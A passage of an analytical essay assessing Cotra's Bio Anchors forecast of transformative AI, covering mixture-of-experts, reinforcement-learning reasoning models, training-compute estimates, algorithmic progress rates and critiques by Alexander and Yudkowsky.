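Mixture-of-experts, the improvement Yudkowsky used as his example, uses only some of a model's parameters to process each token, whereas an ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all of them. The model divides most of its parameters among many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and activates only the few with the highest scores. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert should learn.

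The technique is now common. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 both use it, and *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), a set of lecture slides, charts recent open models with and without it. A dense model with Kimi K2's trillion parameters would use 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, about 31 times as many as Kimi K2. The real saving is smaller, because a dense model could match Kimi K2's performance with fewer parameters.

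Estimates of how much compute mixture-of-experts saves differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues take a factor of two from earlier research and treat it as constant. Forethought cites two other studies, one of which found a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the advantage over dense models grows with compute. If these studies are right, mixture-of-experts is another change of slope, and Gundlach and colleagues have understated how much progress depends on scale.

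Yudkowsky's remarks differ on whether the technique counts as a paradigm shift. He placed a working version of it "very much within the deep learning paradigm", but he also called it a relatively small paradigm shift that would overturn Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. Kimi K2 came out less than four years after his essay, and halving every two years would give a three- to fourfold reduction over that period. Published estimates of the technique's saving include 2, 7 and 20 times. The first is within that reduction and the other two are well above it, so whether the technique passes his test depends on which estimate is used.

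The technique also saves compute differently from how he pictured it. He imagined engineers training slices of a brain-sized network with fewer examples. According to the slides, a mixture-of-experts model needs more data as its total number of parameters grows, including the inactive ones, so the saving comes from doing less computation on each example.

This is a problem for Cotra's training formula. She assumed that each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per input, whereas in Kimi K2 the figure is about 0.06. With running compute held fixed, a sparse model like this has about 31 times as many parameters as a dense one, so her formula gives it about 16 times as many data points and 16 times as much training compute. Developers choose this design because it reduces the compute needed for good performance. The formula doesn't account for a sparse model performing better than a dense one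 with the same running compute, so Cotra could include the benefit only by assuming a smaller model or a faster halving time. Yudkowsky had warned that her parameters might not describe the first successful design. They can describe a sparse model, but they imply that sparsity increases the training compute required when it actually reduces it.

Even so, a factor of 20 is little more than one order of magnitude, and Cotra's distribution spans 22, so mixture-of-experts alone would barely move her median. The estimate would become useless only with several such improvements, or with one whose advantage kept growing over many more orders of magnitude.

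### Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are harder to describe as a discount on compute. Developers take a model that already predicts text well and train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning, trying different approaches and correcting its mistakes. It therefore uses much more compute for each answer than a model that replies immediately.

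The method produced large gains without larger base models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its flagship models improved for 18 months through further training alone. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

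Algorithmic progress would bring a gain of that size in one year at Ho's best guess, or in about 3.3 years at the slow end of his range, twofold per year. But reasoning differs from an ordinary discount on training, which gives the same performance for less compute. Reasoning models need less training for a given score but more compute every time someone uses them. The total saving therefore depends on how many questions the model will answer, and no single multiplier on training compute includes that.

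The gain may also depend strongly on scale. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding success, so it does little for a model that fails at every attempt. Forethought reports that small models trained this way level off at much lower performance than large ones, but considers the evidence only suggestive. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Millidge attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, which had by then allowed ordinary training to produce models good enough to earn some reward.

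If these descriptions are right, a researcher who tried the method on the models of 2019 would have measured a discount of zero and might have abandoned it. Learning from rewards was an old idea that AlphaGo had already used, but the method now worked on language models because enough compute and good text had gone into the starting model. This supports Shulman's argument that software progress partly follows hardware. It also supports Yudkowsky's, since no measurement on earlier language models would have revealed how the compute would become useful.

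### Telling a paradigm shift from ordinary progress

Alexander concludes that "no such shift has occurred" because he sees only two kinks in the history of AI. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew about in 2020. Around 2024, the length of tasks that models could complete jumped when developers learned to use more compute while a model answers. He calls this second change interesting and relevant, but he thinks it fell short of what Yudkowsky had predicted and was probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. Otherwise, models have continued to improve fairly predictably with compute.

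There is a reasonable case against Alexander's view. He compares the shift he has in mind to the invention of the airplane, a much stricter standard than Yudkowsky's "relatively small paradigm shift". The tenfold figure for reasoning comes from early models and will be too low for later ones if the gain grows with scale. Someone who had tracked only the size of base models would have missed most of OpenAI's progress during those 18 months. And compute requirements have fallen much faster than by half every two years, the rate Yudkowsky named, whatever one calls the methods responsible.

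Yudkowsky also expected this kind of dispute. In his 2021 essay, he predicted that somebody in 2040 would say that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, but that nobody could know beforehand which trend the person would pick. Alexander has a partial answer, because Cotra named her trend in advance. She said that progress would come from more compute and from methods that use it more efficiently, and it has. But she expected the methods to improve by about 30% per year, and Alexander now puts the figure at 200%.

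Alexander seems right about the kind of change but too quick to dismiss its effect on the calculation. Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models are still neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and a researcher from 2020 would recognize nearly every part of them. But the transformer was also a neural network trained by gradient descent, and it probably changed what a given amount of compute could achieve more than any other improvement Gundlach and colleagues tested.

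Running the old and new methods at several scales is a more useful test than asking whether the new one is a "paradigm" change. Parallel curves would mean that the new method is a steady discount on compute. Curves with different slopes would mean that the discount depends on how much compute is required. If the old method stopped improving before it matched the new one's results, no discount would describe the difference. By this test, most changes to the transformer since 2017 have been steady discounts, but the transformer itself was not.

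For reasoning models, the test would be to train a much larger model only to predict text and see whether it ever matched a smaller one trained with rewards. Nobody has published such a comparison at the frontier, where it would be extremely expensive, and a cheaper version with small models would miss any advantage that appears only at scale. Forethought adds that reinforcement learning probably matters most for unfamiliar tasks, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure performance on those. The effects of the methods most likely to make a forecast wrong are therefore the hardest to measure before someone pays for the compute.

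## What the models trained since 2020 show about the estimates

By the end of 2026, no model had changed the world as the industrial revolution did, so nobody can yet compare Cotra's distribution with the compute used to train a transformative model. But existing models show how far along her scale companies have come and what a model trained with that much compute can do. Placing a model on the scale requires its training compute, which developers often keep secret, and an estimate of how much training methods have improved since 2020. Those estimates differ enormously.

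### The largest training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly 5,000 times the 10²³ FLOP that companies had reached by 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since then, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for a growing share of these totals. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute for this stage on Grok 4 as on Grok 3, though the ratio alone doesn't give the amount.

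Newer models did not necessarily take more computation. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably less. backslashN (2026) quotes the statement in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the cost of training runs, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions such as Claude Fable. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that a larger run planned for January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Even if an undisclosed run has already taken five times as much computation as Grok 4, the difference matters much less than the conversion to 2020 methods.

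### What those runs are worth in 2020 compute

A model's 2020-equivalent compute is the compute that someone using 2020 methods would have needed to get the same result. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026, after six years of better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given result has halved every 2.5 years, which is near the middle of Cotra's range, it has halved 2.4 times. Each FLOP is then equivalent to 2^2.4, or about 5.3, FLOP in 2020, and the whole run to about 3 × 10²⁷. If efficiency has instead tripled every year, each FLOP is equivalent to 3⁶, or 729, FLOP in 2020, and the whole run to about 4 × 10²⁹.

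| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain in six years | 2020-equivalent FLOP | Compared with the lifetime median (10²⁸) | Compared with the short-horizon median (10³¹) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years (Cotra's range) | 5.3 times | 3 × 10²⁷ | About a quarter | 1/4,000 |
| Halving every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 23 times | 10²⁸ | About equal | 1/900 |
| Threefold per year (Alexander's figure) | 729 times | 4 × 10²⁹ | 36 times | 1/27 |
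| Tenfold per year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000,000 times | 5 × 10³² | 50,000 times | 50 times |

Grok 4 itself came out in 2025, so it benefited from about a year less of improvement in methods. It works out to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the slow rate in the first row and 10²⁹ FLOP at the threefold rate.

Reversing the calculation gives the rate at which algorithms must have improved for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match Cotra's medians. The rate is a factor of about 1.65 per year for the lifetime median, about 5 for the short-horizon median, and about 20 for the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Published estimates fall on both sides of the first two rates, and even 20 is within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50. So whether the run falls below all of Cotra's medians or above several of them depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with biology.

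Cotra meant her caps on algorithmic progress to hold until 2100. At the threefold rate, progress passed the 100-fold cap for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses in 2024 and will pass the 1,000-fold cap for the medium-horizon hypothesis in early 2027.

If the best current models are equivalent to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP and are not transformative, the lifetime hypothesis looks less likely than it did in 2020. This hardly counts against the distribution as a whole, because Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5% of the weight and put 75% on cases that require far more than 10³¹ FLOP or an amount she didn't estimate. At tenfold per year, the evidence against the distribution would be stronger, since companies would also have passed the short-horizon median.

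A single rate for all six years may also hide large changes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss (average error in predicting text, measured before reinforcement learning) of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, analyzed the data with Denain and Cunningham. Their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterward, seven times as fast. More compute, better methods or both could have caused the faster fall, so it doesn't translate directly into a new halving time. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 made compute about three times as effective.

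Pretraining loss also misses part of the improvement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning improved by 6 points per year on that index, so a gain of 22 points would have taken them more than three and a half years. Ho and colleagues' rate, which is close to threefold per year, is based only on loss, by which the two models are nearly equal. This suggests that threefold understates how much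 more capable a given amount of compute has become.

### How close the best models are to the target

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score was above the trend for reasoning models. They also describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

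Ordinary office work was harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, and a model can be very useful without being a satisfactory employee. Still, Cotra's target is a system that can do roughly what a human mind can, and by these results the best models of late 2026 fall short of it. Those models are far more capable than GPT-3, which could not have done either kind of work.

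Test scores don't show how far models are from being transformative, because the index doesn't define a score at which a model becomes so. People who think the remaining gaps are small should expect a transformative model to need about as much computation as companies already use, while those who think the missing abilities are the hard part can still believe it will take 10³⁴ FLOP.

### Parameters and data

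Cotra's central estimate was that a transformative model would have 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The largest models are much smaller, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. According to an unconfirmed leak in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, GPT-6 Astra has about 10¹³ parameters and GPT-4 has an estimated 1.8 × 10¹². If the leak is right, Astra's parameter count is a thirtieth of Cotra's central estimate and at the very bottom of her range.

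Cotra's estimate of the data such a model would need now looks too low. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and the Chinchilla paper found that about 20 would have used the compute better. It also found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which means an exponent of 1 in Cotra's formula instead of 0.8. With the constant of 1,700 from her example, the formula gives about 10 data points per parameter for a model of GPT-3's size but only about 2 for one with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If each token counts as a data point, Chinchilla's ratio calls for about nine times as much data as her formula does for the larger model.

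Later practice moved away from a single ratio. For mixture-of-experts models, the answer depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. Nesov guesses that recent Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters, an eighth of the total, and that the best ratio for such a model is about 60 tokens per active parameter. That is 7.5 tokens per parameter overall. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model of this kind would need

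6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (2.7 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This fits Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ but doesn't confirm the guess, because Nesov had revised his numbers to fit that limit. He also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic train some models past the point where a larger model would have been a better use of the compute.

The Chinchilla ratio gives a fresh estimate of what it would cost to train an ordinary network as large as the one Cotra had in mind. With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 20 tokens for each, training takes

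6 × (3 × 10¹⁴ parameters) × (6 × 10¹⁵ tokens) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP,

which is the median of her short-horizon hypothesis. The match is partly luck. The larger amount of data raises the cost, but each token takes about a third of a second to read, whereas the middle of her short-horizon range is 32 seconds per data point. The result also shows how far companies are from testing her premise that a network of about this size would be enough. It would take 20,000 times the compute of the largest known run. What they have tested is much smaller networks, which turned out to be more useful than a comparison with insects would have suggested.

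### Two different horizons

METR publishes a measure called the time horizon, which people often confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In AXRP's *47* (2026), METR's David Rein explains that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes means it can do about half the tasks that take a person that long, although it may finish them much sooner.

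Cotra's horizon length is instead the amount of experience a model needs in training to get one useful data point. It doesn't determine the length of the tasks the model can complete. A model trained only on predictions that can be scored immediately could still complete a task that takes a person five hours.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander treats the two as the same. He reasons that METR's results have ruled out the "seconds" anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are not AGI. He also doubts that AGI will need a horizon of years, because people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks. Both points may be sensible claims about which tasks AGI has to do, but they don't bear on how much experience makes a data point. The short-horizon hypothesis holds that a roughly brain-sized model would become transformative after training on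 short experiences, and it remains open because nobody has trained such a model.

If anything, METR's results favor it. Most of a language model's data points are single tokens. If each of the 2.7 × 10¹³ tokens in the example above counts as a third of a second, adding a billion reinforcement-learning attempts of an hour each raises the average horizon only from about 0.33 to 0.47 seconds, still below the bottom of Cotra's short-horizon range. Yet models trained on roughly this pattern can do work that takes people hours, which is what one would expect if skills carry over from short experiences to long tasks. Cotra thought such carryover was possible but gave more weight to medium horizons.

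The average doesn't show all of the compute needed, though. A developer may need many attempts at a long task to get one useful signal, and reinforcement learning may take a larger share of compute as tasks get longer. The skills that models still lack may also be the ones they can't learn from shorter tasks.

### What went wrong with the forecast

Alexander takes his explanation for the error in Cotra's forecast from a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox took Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, and replaced its inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections. In Crox's figures, physical compute grows 3.6-fold per year and better algorithms make it 3.0 times as effective each year, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold per year. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold per year from both causes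 together.

Over six years, 10.7-fold annual growth multiplies effective compute by about 1.5 million, while 3.6-fold growth multiplies it by about 2,200, a nearly 700-fold difference. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that difference in orders of magnitude, because Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% per year. Her forecasts of spending and of the price of compute were fairly close. Neither she nor Davidson allowed for companies making their training runs longer.

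These numbers are also uncertain. Epoch AI now estimates that physical training compute has grown fivefold per year since 2020, rather than 3.6-fold. The lower number may be due to projections of slower growth in Crox's figures. If Ho's best guess of tenfold per year for algorithmic progress is right, the combined growth is 50-fold per year, and Cotra's forecast was off by far more than Alexander reports.

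He also finds that the choice of anchors hardly affected the forecast date. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. But at 10.7-fold growth per year, a compute requirement 3,000 times higher delays the forecast by less than three and a half years, so the date can be nearly right even when the compute estimate is wrong by a factor of thousands. The cancellation shows that the middle of the forecast is insensitive to the extreme anchors, but not that it is correct.

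### Were the anchors right?

Alexander leans toward thinking that the anchors were roughly right and one rate was wrong. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030, about what many forecasters expected when Alexander wrote. A simpler calculation gives a similar date. If effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7-fold per year, it reaches the medium-horizon median around 2031. Cotra's broad expectations about where progress would come from also held up better than Yudkowsky's suspicion that the GPT approach would soon level off.

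Correcting the rate alone would not have fixed the forecast in Cotra's original model, however, because she capped the medium-horizon reduction at a factor of 1,000. At threefold per year, algorithms contribute a factor of about 200,000 over those 11 years. Repairing her forecast therefore also requires raising the cap, which means abandoning her view of how much algorithms could improve. Agreement with what forecasters expected in early 2026 is also weak confirmation, because they could be wrong and many of them had learned from her model.

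A reader on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, suggested that social pressure might have predetermined the result without anyone intending to deceive. If Cotra had used a faster rate, she might have adjusted something else to keep the forecast respectable. The reader noted that when she later shortened her timelines, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate, so there were evidently other ways to adjust the model. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, and that rounding its figure in the other direction would still have given a forecast that was much too late. He is right about the study's main figure, since halving every 16 months gives a factor of 23 over six years, compared with 729 at threefold per year. But OpenAI also found much shorter halving times for translation and Go, which gave Cotra grounds for at least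 considering a much faster rate, whatever her reasons for choosing a slower one.

The less flattering view is that the anchors cover too wide a range to be proved wrong. Their medians run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, 13 orders of magnitude, and the full distribution is wider still. Suppose a company trained an undisputed AGI tomorrow with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who thought algorithms had improved 1.65-fold per year could say that the lifetime anchor had been exactly right. An annual improvement of 5-fold would instead support the short-horizon anchor, and 20-fold the medium-horizon one. Choosing between them would depend on how much people had learned about training since 2020, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph, and no fact about brains would help.

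He was too pessimistic about measuring the rate of algorithmic progress. Researchers have now measured it in several ways, and most found a faster rate than Cotra's, as Hobbhahn had guessed in 2022. But the measurements came too late for Cotra to use, and they still disagree by enough to move a single training run from one of her anchors to another. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that her elaborate model depended on one or two poorly supported numbers. He mainly blamed the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost in passing.
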